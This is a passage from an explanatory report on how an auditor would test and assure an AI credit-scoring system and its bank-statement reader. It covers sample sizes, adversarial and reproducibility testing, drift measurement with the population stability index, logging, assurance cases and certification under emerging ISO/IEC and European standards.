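The auditor has to choose a row before starting. An auditor who moved to the second row after a failure on test 2,900, then to the third after another failure, would pass too many bad systems.

#### Only the conditions sampled

The bound applies only to statements like the ones in the test. Suppose all 3,000 test statements came from last year's applicants, and then a new bank opens whose statements have an unusual layout. If 1 percent of next year's applicants use that bank and the reader gets half their incomes wrong, it will fail at least five times in 1,000, even though the bound was calculated correctly from last year's statements.

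Rare conditions are hard to test even if they were present last year. If one statement in 1,000 is a photograph of a crumpled page, a random sample of 3,000 will contain about three of them. To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 for crumpled pages, the auditor would need 3,000 crumpled pages. Doing the same for six conditions would take 18,000 tests, and testing every pair of conditions would take another 45,000. Most auditors would have to accept a weaker bound for some of them, such as the 1 percent bound that 300 tests without a failure would give.

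The tests also have to be independent. Suppose the lender wants to show that its model would survive a recession, and replays 3,000 loans from the last one. Those borrowers all faced the same interest rates and the same job losses. The test gives a lot of evidence about that recession but very little about others, because it covers only one.

#### An attacker doesn't sample at random

Suppose a certain combination of answers on the form makes the model approve anybody, and honest applicants enter it once in a million applications. A random test of 3,000 applications has a 99.7 percent chance of missing it. An attacker who finds it can sell it to others and use it every time, so the failure rate under attack is 100 percent.

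Attackers also adapt. If the lender blocks one trick, they look for another that still gets through. Testing against a fixed list of known attacks is useful for checking whether the lender has dealt with them, but a determined attacker will try attacks that aren't on the list.

Human testers who are free to change their methods imitate attackers better, but their results still support only a modest claim. If none of ten testers succeeds, as the lender's security statement requires, up to 26 percent of similar testers might still succeed with the same time and number of attempts. The result doesn't apply to more skilled attackers or to someone who has stolen a copy of the model. An auditor should therefore report who tried, what they knew and how long they had, and shouldn't present the result as a general probability of attack.

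### Would another laboratory get the same result?

A second laboratory can easily repeat a test of the basic credit model, but the income reader's answers vary. Even if a standard requires only that measured properties stay stable, as Bisconti and Galisai propose, laboratories still need to know how much variation to expect.

#### More questions or more runs?

A score on a set of questions varies for two reasons. Some questions are harder than others, so a different set would give a different score, and the model may answer the same question differently on another run. For *n* questions with *r* runs of each:

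*Standard error = √(B/n + W/(n × r))*

*B* is the variance between questions and *W* is the variance between runs of the same question. Suppose *B* is 0.10 and *W* is 0.06, which would fit a model that answers about 80 percent correctly. With 200 questions and one run of each, the margin of error is 5.5 percentage points. Running each question ten times reduces it only to 4.5 points. Asking 1,000 different questions once each reduces it to 2.5 points and takes half as many queries as the ten repeated runs.

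NIST made this kind of separation more precise in its February 2026 report, AI 800-3. NIST tested 22 leading language models on three common benchmarks and analysed the results with a statistical model that also estimates how hard each question is. This often measured the uncertainty more precisely than current methods do. An auditor could use this method to see whether a vendor's small improvement is more than chance.

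#### Small choices in the set-up

The same model can get different scores depending on how a laboratory handles refusals. Suppose the income reader gets 96 of 100 statements right, misreads one, and declines to read three because they contain personal data. A laboratory would report 96 percent if it counted the refusals as errors and 99 percent if it left them out. If it reworded the instructions and got correct answers on two of the three refused statements, it would report 98 percent.

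The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in 2026. The guidance warns that evaluators can significantly misjudge what a model can do if they rely on default settings or fit their instructions too closely to the test. Evaluators who adjust the instructions should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

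The Network recommends scoring different models' answers in the same way, but not always giving the models identical instructions, because instructions that suit one model may reveal little about another. In the lender's audit, the investors want to know how the installed system behaves, so the auditor should use the lender's own instructions and settings, even if better ones exist.

The hardware can matter too. A vendor might reduce the precision of a model's calculations so that it runs more cheaply. Under the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3, organisations should check that the model still meets its robustness thresholds after such a change.

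The size of these effects depends on the model, the task and the change, so an auditor can't correct someone else's score with a standard adjustment, but can measure the differences instead. Suppose five laboratories test the same income reader and report that it reads 98.9, 98.4, 98.8, 97.9 and 98.6 percent of statements correctly. If the pass mark is 98.5 percent, three laboratories pass it and two fail it. Suppose also that when one laboratory repeats its own test, the results typically differ by only a tenth of a percentage point. Most of the variation must then come from differences between the laboratories, which repeating the test in one laboratory would not reveal.

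A standard could require a trial like this before setting a pass mark. If the laboratories' results differ by more than half a point, the standard should either specify the set-up more tightly or avoid a pass mark that depends on a half-point difference.

#### NIST's guidance

NIST's main guidance on benchmark tests, AI 800-2, is still preliminary. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The Network's July guidance still refers to that draft. AI 800-2 is voluntary and covers three stages: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

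Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that evaluators should make reliability an objective alongside accuracy. The lender's case supports this. Two income readers could each be right 98 percent of the time, while one always fails on the same few layouts and the other fails unpredictably. The lender could send those layouts to its staff, but it would have no such remedy for the unpredictable reader.

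Neither document would be enough to determine whether a system is resilient. NIST's draft concerns automated benchmarks, and the Network's document leaves out adversarial testing and tests of how likely a model is to behave in particular ways.

#### Leaked questions

A vendor can train a model on a published test without realising it, because training data often include large amounts of internet text. Suppose a model can answer 80 percent of new questions correctly, and 300 of a test's 1,000 questions were in its training data. If it gets all 300 right, it will score 86 percent.

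As with the accuracy test for credit models, the usual protection is to keep the test data private. In July 2026 NIST launched AITE, a programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, it will start with large models that process both images and text. The income reader is a model of this kind, but a good score on NIST's images wouldn't show that it can read bank statements.

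An auditor can also compare scores on old and new material. If the income reader gets 99 percent on a public set of sample statements and 94 percent on statements issued last month, leaked answers could explain the gap. The newer statements could also be harder, so the auditor should have people read both sets to check that they are about equally difficult.

### What the new standards would add

#### The testing series

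ISO/IEC 42119 is a series on testing all types of AI. Part 2, published in November 2025, bases the choice of tests on risk (ISO/IEC, 2025). The organisation lists what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how serious each failure would be, and then chooses tests for the worst risks. The auditor can challenge this assessment, for example if the lender's list doesn't include an outage at the credit bureau.

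Part 2 also includes disaster and recovery testing among the ordinary software tests that can apply to AI. This is useful because the robustness series mostly covers what a model does while it is running.

Other parts would supply some of the methods. ISO/IEC (2026) has a final draft of Part 3, which covers verification and validation through formal methods, simulation and evaluation. Part 7 will give guidance on red teaming, in which testers act as adversaries. Part 8 covers systems that generate text from text prompts, and ISO/IEC plans to include requirements as well as guidance. InDiplomacy (2026) reports that Singapore proposed Part 8, which focuses on benchmarking and red teaming, and put it before the international committee in April.

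Together, these documents could make it much easier to tell whether somebody tested a system competently, but they are less likely to settle whether the system passed.

#### The cybersecurity draft

CEN and CENELEC submitted prEN 18282 for public enquiry in May 2026, and its catalogue entry gives a publication date of January 2027. The draft covers five kinds of threat:

- tampering with training data;
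- tampering with a model, or with ready-made parts used to build it;
- inputs designed to cause a mistake;
- attacks that extract confidential information;
- weaknesses in the model's own design.

For each threat, the draft has separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling an attack. This is broader than most robustness tests, which check only whether the model's answer is right. For example, a lender might be unable to prevent every misleading document but could detect a sudden run of similar ones and send them to staff.

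The draft also has clauses on what testers should assume an attacker knows, which events trigger new tests, and acceptance criteria. It is meant to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal. How much these help an auditor will depend on whether they include specific values or leave the provider to choose them.

If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, providers can use another and justify it in their documentation. This flexibility is sensible in a field where methods change quickly, but two auditors could disagree about what was attainable. CEN-CENELEC also states that nobody can eliminate every cybersecurity risk and that the measures don't guarantee protection against all attacks. Ordinary computer security is outside the draft's scope, so the lender would need other standards to deal with a stolen staff password.

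#### Where accuracy and robustness went

The European committee JTC 21 has moved accuracy and robustness out of prEN 18229-2. Portail Qualité listed that draft as covering both subjects in November 2025, but as covering transparency by July 2026. No draft on the committee's list then had accuracy or robustness in its title.

Accuracy and robustness are now separate projects. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists accuracy as Part 4, with the planned number EN 18229-4, and DIN lists robustness as Part 5, EN 18229-5. Both projects began on 4 August 2026. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes Part 4 as containing requirements and guidance for organisations in any sector.

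The change is easy to miss. DIN's entry for Part 2 still has the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", above a summary about transparency. A guide to robustness from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, also refers to prEN 18229-2. A vendor who followed either reference could get the wrong document.

The new projects can build on an earlier draft that covered both accuracy and robustness. According to ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2* (2025), a Serbian catalogue entry, the comment period for that draft closed on 6 January 2026. But time is short. EN 18286 took about a year to get from public enquiry to legal effect. At that speed, the new drafts would have to reach enquiry by about December 2026 to be ready when the duties for credit scoring begin.

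The standards may also be too general. Tamponi and colleagues note that the Commission asked for standards with at least a range of technical options and guidance on applying them. In their view, neither the published nor the planned robustness standards were that detailed in 2025. Like Bisconti and Galisai, they want detailed standards for each field, but they would add a shared repository where providers could suggest new tests and report how well existing ones worked. A repository could change faster than a standard, but someone would have to prevent vendors from filling it with tests that favor their own products.

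### The guidance an auditor would need

An auditor would first need a fault model, which is a list of what could go wrong and how badly. For consumer credit, it might include blank fields, swapped digits, amounts in the wrong currency, out-of-date credit records, an outage at the credit bureau and a sharp rise in unemployment. A credit profile could set a minimum list, and each lender would add faults from its own complaints and incident records. Each lender should also publish the faults it considered but didn't test. Investors could then see, for example, that nobody had tested the model on a recession.

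A resilience test should define the attackers rather than list attacks. The definition should specify what the attackers want, what they know about the system, what they can change, how many attempts they get, and how much time and money they can spend. A lender might require one test by outsiders who have only the application form, and another by people with the knowledge of a former employee. The definition should have an expiry date, because better tools may let an attacker do more with the same money.

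The failure rate that the lender wants to rule out should determine the sample size. The standard should require auditors to fix the number of tests and the permitted failures in advance, to count separate documents rather than repeated runs of the same one, and to report a separate result for each condition. If the income reader made no errors on 2,900 clear scans and eight on 100 blurred ones, the overall error rate of 0.27 percent would hide an error rate of 8 percent on blurred scans.

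Thresholds are easier to discuss as numbers of people. If the lender receives 200,000 applications a year, a misreading rate of 1 in 1,000 affects 200 applicants. That may be tolerable if most of the errors are small and staff check every refusal. But if the lender automatically refuses all 200, a public authority might reasonably set a lower threshold.

Recovery tests need the most additional guidance, because the robustness series contains so little. The auditor could cut off the credit bureau's data or install a faulty update in a copy of the lender's system, then time the recovery. The timing should start when the fault occurs, not when the alarm sounds. Suppose a bad update goes live at 9:00, an alarm sounds at 11:00 and staff restore the old version at 11:20. The restoration took 20 minutes, but the model made bad decisions for two hours and 20 minutes. At 60 applications an hour, the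 lender has 140 decisions to find and reconsider, and the auditor should check that it can do this.

The auditor should also check any plan to hand the work to people. If each application takes a person 20 minutes, the lender would need 20 trained staff to keep up with 60 an hour. Full-scale drills are expensive, so an auditor will rarely see many of them. Even after five successful drills, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 45 percent. Describing what happened in each drill would be more useful than reporting a success rate of 100 percent.

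## What testing leaves unassured over a system's life

Suppose the lender's model passes every test for bias and resilience in March. The investors will still be relying on it in September, but by then the lender will have released another version, different people will be applying for loans, and the supplier of the language model that reads bank statements may have changed that model too. Tests also can't cover decisions made before there was anything to test, such as the decision to use a model at all.

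### From choosing the model to switching it off

The table follows the credit model through its life. Most of the standards in the last column come from Portail Qualité's July 2026 list of major AI standards, and "none" means no title on that list deals specifically with the subject.

| Point in the model's life | Claim someone relies on | What a test can show | What only records or controls can show | Standard |
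|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of purpose | A model is a sensible way to decide these loans | The model ranks past borrowers better than the lender's old rules did | Which alternatives the lender considered and whom it consulted | None; a European report on assessing the impact on fundamental rights is in development |
| Origin of the data | The training data are accurate, lawful and relevant | A sample of default labels matches the payment records | Where the data came from, what the vendor deleted, and whether it had permission to use them | ISO/IEC 5259 and 8183 (published); prEN 18284 (in development) |
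| Bought-in models | The language model is good enough to read bank statements | It reads a sample of statements correctly | What its developer trained it on and when it last changed | ISO/IEC 12792, on transparency (published); none on suppliers' changes |
| Human review | Staff catch the model's mistakes | Staff spot a certain share of planted errors | Whether staff have the time and authority to overrule the model | ISO/IEC 42105 and prEN 18229-3 (in development) |
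| Updates | The new version is at least as good as the old one | How both versions rank the same loans | Who approved the release and how many failed versions came before it | EN 18286 (published) |
| Monitoring | The lender will notice if the model gets worse | An alarm goes off when testers feed in altered data | Whether anyone acted on earlier alarms | EN 18286 (published); ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1, on logging (in development) |
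| Incidents | The lender finds and corrects harmful decisions | Staff can restore the old version in a drill | What has gone wrong before, including near misses | ISO/IEC 25870, on reporting (in development) |
| Withdrawal | The old model no longer affects anyone, and the lender can still answer complaints about it | The old model no longer returns scores | Which other systems used its scores, and the data behind each past decision | None |

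More testing would fill few of the gaps in the fourth column. A model's purpose can also change while its software stays the same. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes how financial firms use scorecards to approve loans, decide which customers in arrears to pursue, and choose who receives offers. A score that ranks applicants well may be poor at predicting which customers in arrears will pay. The lender should therefore record which use it tested and treat any other use as untested.

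A test of data can examine only what is still there. An auditor might find that 198 of 200 default labels match the payment records and never learn that the vendor deleted 10,000 awkward loans before training. The vendor may not know the full history either. Bisconti and Galisai point out that many providers depend on data that others collected, or on open data with incomplete documentation. They think requiring complete control over all data would block legitimate development, so they would ask for more evidence where bad data could do more harm.

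#### Do the reviewers review?

A lender might defend its model by saying that staff check every refusal. If they uphold 99 percent of refusals, either the model is very good or staff are not checking closely. An auditor could find out which by including 100 invented applications that the model has wrongly refused among those staff review. If staff correct 20 of these refusals, the review catches about a fifth of such mistakes.

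Staff who know that an auditor is visiting may take more care than usual, so the auditor should also look at ordinary working records. Suppose the lender refuses 80,000 applications a year and has five reviewers who each work 1,600 hours. They can spend at most six minutes on average on each refusal. If the logs show that a typical review takes 20 seconds, the reviewers are doing less than the lender claims.

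People can also trust a system too much because it passed its tests. Emma McGuigan, AI programme lead at BCS, the UK's professional body for IT, gives the example of Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, in a BCS interview with Cooper. Horizon had passed its tests, people assumed it was infallible, and a devastating miscarriage of justice followed. Horizon used fixed rules rather than AI, but a reviewer who assumes a credit model must be right could make the same mistake.

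### How test results expire

Updates and drift can make a test result out of date. In a lending system, drift happens when different people start applying, or when the same kinds of people become more or less likely to repay, perhaps because interest rates have risen. A result can also go out of date when the criteria change, such as when a public authority lowers the gap it will tolerate.

The lender also learns about its model's accuracy slowly. The accuracy test proposed earlier uses all the loans granted in one calendar year and follows each for 12 months, so the newest loan is a year old and the oldest is two when the results are complete.

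With two updates a year, the lender never has complete results for the version it is using. If version A runs from January to June, its last loans complete their 12 months the following June, when the lender is about to replace version C with version D. The lender can run version D on old loans before releasing it, but those applicants came from an earlier period.

A lack of reported problems may reassure people more than it should. McGuigan argues that people trust a system more the longer it runs, while any bias in it remains.

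### Measuring drift

Because outcomes arrive so late, lenders watch for changes in who is applying. The usual measure is the population stability index (PSI). The lender sorts applicants into bands and compares each band's share now with its share among the people on whom it built or tested the model:

*PSI = the sum, over all bands, of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)*

Suppose the lender uses three income bands:

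| Income | Share at testing | Share now | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 30% | −0.20 × ln(0.6) = 0.102 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 40% | 0.20 × ln(2) = 0.139 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.24 |

By convention, an index below 0.1 needs no action, one between 0.1 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and one above 0.25 suggests the model may need rebuilding. The lender's index is just below 0.25.

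But 0.25 has no special meaning. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces both cut-offs to a 1994 example by Lewis, who named the index. *Statistical properties of the population stability index* (Yurdakul and Naranjo) notes that banks use them without reference to how often they give a false alarm or miss a real change.

The result also depends on how the lender draws the bands. Suppose the lender splits the high band in two and finds that the lower part has grown from 15 to 20 percent of applicants and the upper part from 5 to 20 percent. The index for the same applicants is now 0.32, which changes the result from "investigate" to "rebuild".

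#### Small samples and large ones

With few applicants, the index can be high by chance. Even if nothing has really changed, its average is roughly the number of bands minus one, divided by the number of applicants. For ten bands and 50 applicants, that is 9 ÷ 50, or 0.18, which is above the lower cut-off.

Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million samples for each of several cases. With ten equal bands and no real change, the index reached 0.25 about 24 percent of the time in samples of 50 applicants and less than 1 percent of the time in samples of 100. When they introduced a moderate change, equivalent to a true index of 0.1, the index almost never reached 0.25 in samples of 500.

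They treat that last result as a failure to detect the change. The cut-off seems a better explanation, since a large sample should give an index close to 0.1 if that is the true value. Nobody has shown that a model stops working at an index of 0.25.

They propose first choosing the largest tolerable shift in any band, such as five percentage points, and then testing whether the data show a bigger one. This is an improvement because the lender can work out how such a shift would affect defaults. Suppose 12 percent of low earners default, 8 percent of middle earners and 4 percent of high earners. If five in every 100 applicants moved from the high band to the low one, the average default rate would rise by 0.4 of a percentage point. It is much easier for the lender to decide whether it could accept that rise than whether it could accept an index of 0.25.

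#### Changes the index can't see

The index doesn't show whether a change is good or bad. If the lender's applicants had gone from 30/30/40 to 50/30/20, becoming poorer instead of richer, the index would still be 0.24. It would be zero if every band's default rate doubled while the bands stayed the same size.

It doesn't show the cause either. Du Pisanie and colleagues imagine a scorecard that treats more than two credit enquiries in two months as a sign of high risk. A new credit company then checks everyone's record for marketing, which adds an enquiry to each file. The scorecard now rates many people as riskier although nothing about them has changed.

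They also warn against watching only the average predicted risk, because two changes can cancel out. Applicants' incomes and debts might both rise, for example, and leave the average unchanged. The lender should check each input separately, as well as the final scores.

### A rule for re-testing

The customary cut-offs don't determine when to test again, so someone has to write a rule in advance. Repeating every test constantly would cost too much, so Bisconti and Galisai propose that standards separate what a provider can monitor continuously, what needs periodic testing, and which changes need a formal reassessment.

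For the credit model, a rule might look like this:

| Part of the rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Baseline | The applicants in the last full test |
| Measures, checked monthly | Income bands, other main inputs, scores, approval rates, missed first payments, and how often staff overrule the model |
| Limits | No income band moves by more than five percentage points, measured on at least 1,000 applicants; separate limits for the other measures |
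| The lender's own changes | A new version, a new cut-off or a new use for the scores |
| Suppliers' changes | A new version of the language model, or a change in what the credit bureau records |
| Expiry date | A full test at least every 12 months, even if nothing else triggers one |
| Response | Which tests to repeat, how soon, who decides, and whether lending continues in the meantime |
| Record | Every trigger, including any the lender decided to ignore, with its reasons |

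The choice of baseline can hide a gradual shift. Suppose the low band shrinks by five percentage points each quarter and the high band grows by five. A lender that compared each quarter with the one before would get an index below 0.02 every time, so no alarm would go off as the applicants went from 50/30/20 to 30/30/40 over a year.

The lender can often respond without running a full test. If the income mix has changed, it can take the loans from its last accuracy test, multiply the weight of those to high earners by 2 and those to low earners by 0.6, and recalculate the result. This estimates how well the model ranks today's mix of applicants without a year's wait. The estimate assumes that people in each income band still behave as they did, so a jump in missed first payments should lead to a more thorough investigation.

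Who can waive the rule matters as much as the limits. If the sales director can postpone a test whenever it would interrupt lending, the rule gives investors very little protection.

### When a supplier makes the change

The lender can schedule its own updates, but it may not notice a supplier's. The language model that reads bank statements runs on its developer's computers, so the developer could change it without changing any of the lender's files.

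A contract can help. The lender could ask for 30 days' notice of any change, a version number with every answer, and the right to stay on the old version while it tests the new one, and to be told about faults that other customers find. A small lender may not have the bargaining power to get all this from a frontier developer.

The lender can still test for changes that nobody announced. Suppose it keeps 300 bank statements whose correct income it knows, and runs them through the language model every night. If a change affected 1 percent of statements, there would be a 95 percent chance that the 300 included at least one affected statement. If it affected 1 in 1,000, the chance would be only 26 percent, and repeating the test the next night wouldn't help much because the statements would be the same. The lender would also need to know how much the answers normally vary from night to night.

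Tests like this can catch a change in behaviour, but the lender needs information from the developer to explain it. *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (ISO/IEC 12792, 2025) classifies the information that different people may need about an AI system. It could give the lender and the developer a shared vocabulary for a contract, but it doesn't oblige the developer to disclose anything.

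### What the logs would hold

If an applicant complains in October about a refusal in April, the lender needs to know which version of the system made the decision and what data it used. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide from a German technology association that advises companies on AI, says these logs are meant to help detect risks and significant modifications, help the provider monitor the system after release, and help the organisation that uses the system monitor its operation.

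The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must include the start and end of each use and who verified the results. The Act has no such list for credit scoring, so the vendor has to work out which events to log.

Two draft standards would help with this. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international one, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical foundation, while the European one, prEN 18229-1, adapts it to the AI Act and carries the presumption of conformity. In June, the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one was at public enquiry. BSI's *BS EN 18229-1 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) dates the British edition of the European draft to 28 May.

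According to VDE's summary of the earlier drafts, ISO/IEC 24970 calls for logging during routine operation, during automated checks and when people intervene. For errors, it covers the message, severity, retries, fallback and recovery. The European draft distinguishes changes inside the system, such as its performance or data, from changes outside it, such as its users or environment. Under this draft, providers should use their risk management to choose which events to log.

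Detailed error records are useful but won't catch every mistake. If the language model reads £3,400 as £34,000, nothing would trigger an error report, and an auditor could find the mistake only if the lender had kept the original statement and the figure the model returned. Bisconti and Galisai therefore propose that logs include inputs, outputs, the model's confidence, its version and the data sources it used at the time, and that they be protected against tampering. The ISO/IEC draft includes a sample data structure but doesn't require a fixed format, so logs may differ considerably between lenders.

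Log retention is another problem. According to VDE's summary, firms should keep logs long term only if they need them for regulatory or legal purposes, which protects applicants' privacy. But a five-year loan can outlast the model that approved it by several years. By then, the developer may also have withdrawn the old language model, so nobody could rerun it and the logged answer would be the only evidence left. The lender should decide which records to keep before it switches a model off, because it can't recreate them afterwards.

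### Assurance cases

The lender now has test results, logs, a re-testing rule and some promises from suppliers. An assurance case explains how these are meant to support a claim. A small one for the credit model might start like this:

- **Claim.** From January to June, version 7 of the model ranks at least 75 percent of pairs of applicants correctly.
- **Argument.** Version 7 ranked past borrowers well. If today's applicants resemble them and repay at similar rates, and if the lender runs the version it tested on correct data, version 7 should rank today's applicants well too.

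The rest of the case breaks the argument into steps.

| Step | Evidence | Known doubt | Update trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 7 ranked past borrowers well | 78 percent of pairs correct on 5,000 loans, with a margin of error of 2.5 points | Nobody knows whether the people the lender refused would have repaid | A new version, or 12 months since the test |
| Today's applicants resemble those borrowers | No income band has moved by more than five points | They may differ in ways the lender doesn't measure | A shift of more than five points |
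| Similar people still repay at similar rates | Missed first payments haven't risen | Most defaults come later, and the loans don't include a recession | A rise in missed first payments or a sharp rise in unemployment |
| The data going in are correct | No misread incomes in 3,000 bank statements | Few of the statements were blurred | A new version of the language model, or an unfamiliar statement layout |
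| The lender runs the version it tested | The log records version 7 for every decision | The lender can't see changes inside the language model | A different version number, or a failed nightly test |

If the supplier replaces the language model, the lender can see which steps to check again and which results still stand. Investors can also see that the third step is the weakest, because the only evidence for it is an early sign of trouble. A report that gave only the 78 percent would have omitted the assumption.

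Bisconti and Galisai think assurance cases suit AI because engineers often can't explain a model's workings well enough to prove it is safe. They add that assessors need a template and a shared vocabulary before they can challenge a case's logic, and that developing these will take time and trials on many products.

#### Writing towards the answer

The main criticism of assurance cases is that the people who write them usually want the system approved, so they start from the claim that it is safe and look for evidence to support it. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board, although the aircraft had a safety case (an assurance case about safety). Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that work on the safety case had suffered from a widespread assumption that the Nimrod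 was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

The lender could fall into the same habit. An analyst who knows version 7 is due on Monday may write "no recession in the data" in the doubts column and do nothing more about it.

Defenders of assurance cases can reply that the method allows for challenge if somebody insists on it. The lender can fix the claim and its pass mark before collecting evidence. It can require the case to include evidence against the claim as well as for it, and pay an outsider to look for reasons each step might be false. The triggers also commit the lender to saying what would change its conclusion.

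These are good replies, but they depend on the outsider having enough time and independence to find something inconvenient. A lender that instead just files its test reports is still assuming that next year's borrowers will behave like last year's, without having to write that assumption down.

#### How automated vehicles do it

Automated vehicles already have a standard built around assurance cases. UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the American safety organisation UL, requires a safety case that covers the vehicle's whole life, including maintenance and updates. It gives developers long lists of hazards and common oversights to consider, but doesn't set a pass mark for driving performance. It also calls for independent assessment and for developers to measure whether the claims in the safety case still hold once vehicles are on the road.

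A credit version could include similar lists, with items such as applicants paid in cash, joint accounts, people who have recently changed their names and an outage at the credit bureau. A lender could decide that an item didn't apply but would have to explain why. This would make it harder to write a case that covered only the convenient risks.

The measurements would be harder to copy, because a developer usually finds out when one of its vehicles hits something, whereas a lender never learns that someone it refused would have repaid. UL 4600 is also new, and much of the experience behind it comes from older industries such as nuclear power and railways. Portail Qualité's list doesn't include a standard specifically on assurance cases for AI.

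### A procedure for the whole life, and two pilots

Kim and colleagues have built a procedure that outsiders can use at any stage from the first idea to monitoring. It doesn't have a separate stage for withdrawal. It has four parts:

1. **A responsibility matrix** sets six groups (leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and affected communities) against the stages of the system's life. The assessor fills in how involved each group is at each stage.
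2. **An interview protocol** has questions for each group about what it was responsible for and how it did the work.
3. **A maturity matrix** grades 41 subjects, such as data collection and monitoring, as "lagging", "basic", "intermediate" or "industry-leading". Each subject gets one grade for the process and another for the outcome.
4. **A report template** states what the assessor examined, gives an overall rating and recommends how to reach the next grade.

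The grades can be specific. In the part on responding to harm, for example, a system is graded only "basic" if its developers have a way to restore the old version but may never have tested that method.

A single "lagging" grade among the 82 gives the system an overall rating of not meeting baseline industry expectations. This stops a company from hiding a serious weakness behind a good average. But the subjects all count equally, so a lender with one badly documented stage would get the same overall rating as a lender that was "lagging" at everything, and investors would need to read the whole grid to tell them apart.

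The whole system gets a different rating, "inadequate access", if the assessor can't see enough to grade every subject. A lender that expected a bad grade might withhold a document to get this rating instead, since it leaves readers unsure what went wrong.

#### What the pilots found

Two of the researchers tried the procedure on two real systems. One labelled business documents at a large private firm, where they interviewed four employees. The other was a tool for allocating housing assistance at a public agency, where they interviewed seven people, including three end-users. They revised the materials after the first pilot.

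At the private firm, leaders pushed for the tool because they wanted to show that they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was feasible. The team had not properly consulted the intended users, and one designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". Users responded badly to it in testing, and the firm never deployed it. Better accuracy tests would not have prevented this, because the firm had chosen the wrong purpose for the tool.

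At the housing agency, an end-user wanted to know how the tool affected people downstream but had no way to find out. Both projects had also lost knowledge when staff left, and three successive teams had worked on the housing tool. Kim and colleagues conclude that if money is short, assurance may be most valuable at the very beginning, when problems are cheaper to fix and people still remember why they made their decisions.

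They also showed the procedure to six experts, three with backgrounds in large financial firms, two from carmakers and one from a non-profit. Most found it comprehensive and thought that experienced assessors could use it. Their doubts were more informative:

- One said several times that it was too high-level.
- Another thought it less applicable to general-purpose AI.
- Some wanted a separate role for "integrators", or different stages, when a company builds on someone else's model. The lender is in this position.
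- One could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with agreeing to third-party assurance.

#### What eleven interviews can't show

The pilots show that outsiders can use the procedure to find real problems. There was no comparison, so they don't show that it finds more problems than an experienced auditor would without it. The study also doesn't report whether two separate teams would give the same system the same grades, which matters if investors are to compare lenders.

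The biggest gap is in the evidence about outcomes. The researchers did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, so they tested the interviews much more thoroughly than the half of the matrix that grades outcomes. They also did not interview anyone from the affected communities, and one end-user doubted that people in need of housing would understand the questions.

The experts' approval is weak evidence too. The researchers recruited them through their own contacts and referrals, and the experts judged the procedure from a short presentation without using it. PwC, which sells assurance services, also sponsored the research centre that helped fund the work.

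Kim and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They say a proper test would be a randomised study over several years, in which organisations acted on the recommendations and researchers compared their systems with others. Until someone does that, the procedure rests partly on the premise that how an organisation designs and governs a system shapes how the system behaves. Kim and colleagues call this premise widely accepted, but they did not test it.

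## Whether certified processes predict how systems behave

The case for standards that set outcomes and processes depends on whether a well-run organisation builds better-behaved AI, which Kim and colleagues did not test. If it does, a certificate for the lender's processes gives investors some information about next year's model, which no test of this year's model can do. Otherwise, the certificate shows little more than that the lender keeps good records.

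### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate records that an outside certifier examined how the lender manages AI, within a stated scope, and found that it met the standard.

ISO/IEC 42006 sets the rules for the certifier. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board, reproduces many of them alongside the general rules for certifying management systems. The certifier audits the lender in two stages before issuing the certificate, returns at least once a year, and repeats the full assessment in the third year.

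Each auditor needs a university-level education, four years of work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI systems, and 24 hours of audit training. Until 2027, someone can lead an audit after taking part in three audits of information security management instead of three audits of AI management. The lender's lead auditor could therefore be new to auditing AI.

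The certifier may not advise the lender on managing AI, security, data protection or risk, or carry out the lender's internal audits. It may run public training courses and check whether a client is ready for the audit. On its *ISO/IEC 42001* page, BSI offers the standard, training, a pre-certification assessment and the certificate. The rules permit this as long as BSI keeps the training generic and uses the assessment only to settle the scope and check the client's readiness. They also allow the lender to choose and pay its certifier.

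#### How close the auditor gets to the model

The auditor must determine whether the lender has achieved the objectives it set for managing AI. If one objective was to keep the gap in approval rates below five percentage points, the auditor would need evidence about the gap and could ask for the lender's test results. The audit can therefore examine the model's behaviour more directly than critics sometimes assume, although the lender chooses its own objectives.

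The lender can also ask to withhold source code or raw data as confidential. The certifier then decides whether it can audit the management system without them, and must refuse to go ahead if it can't.

Audit time depends partly on staffing. When NSAI, Ireland's standards authority, plans an audit, it considers how many employees work on AI and how complex the systems are. A lender with 12 employees working on AI might get a short audit even if it uses its model to decide 200,000 applications a year.

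Neither standard sets a pass mark for the model. According to Compact, ISO/IEC 42006 doesn't cover assurance of individual AI systems. Certificates must state that they don't authorise the holder to label products, processes or services. According to ISO (2025), a company needs a separate product scheme to put a mark of conformity on an AI product, although that scheme can reuse the management certificate to avoid duplicate tests. NABCB's checklist notes that a certification audit is not a legal compliance audit.

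### The missing evidence on AI

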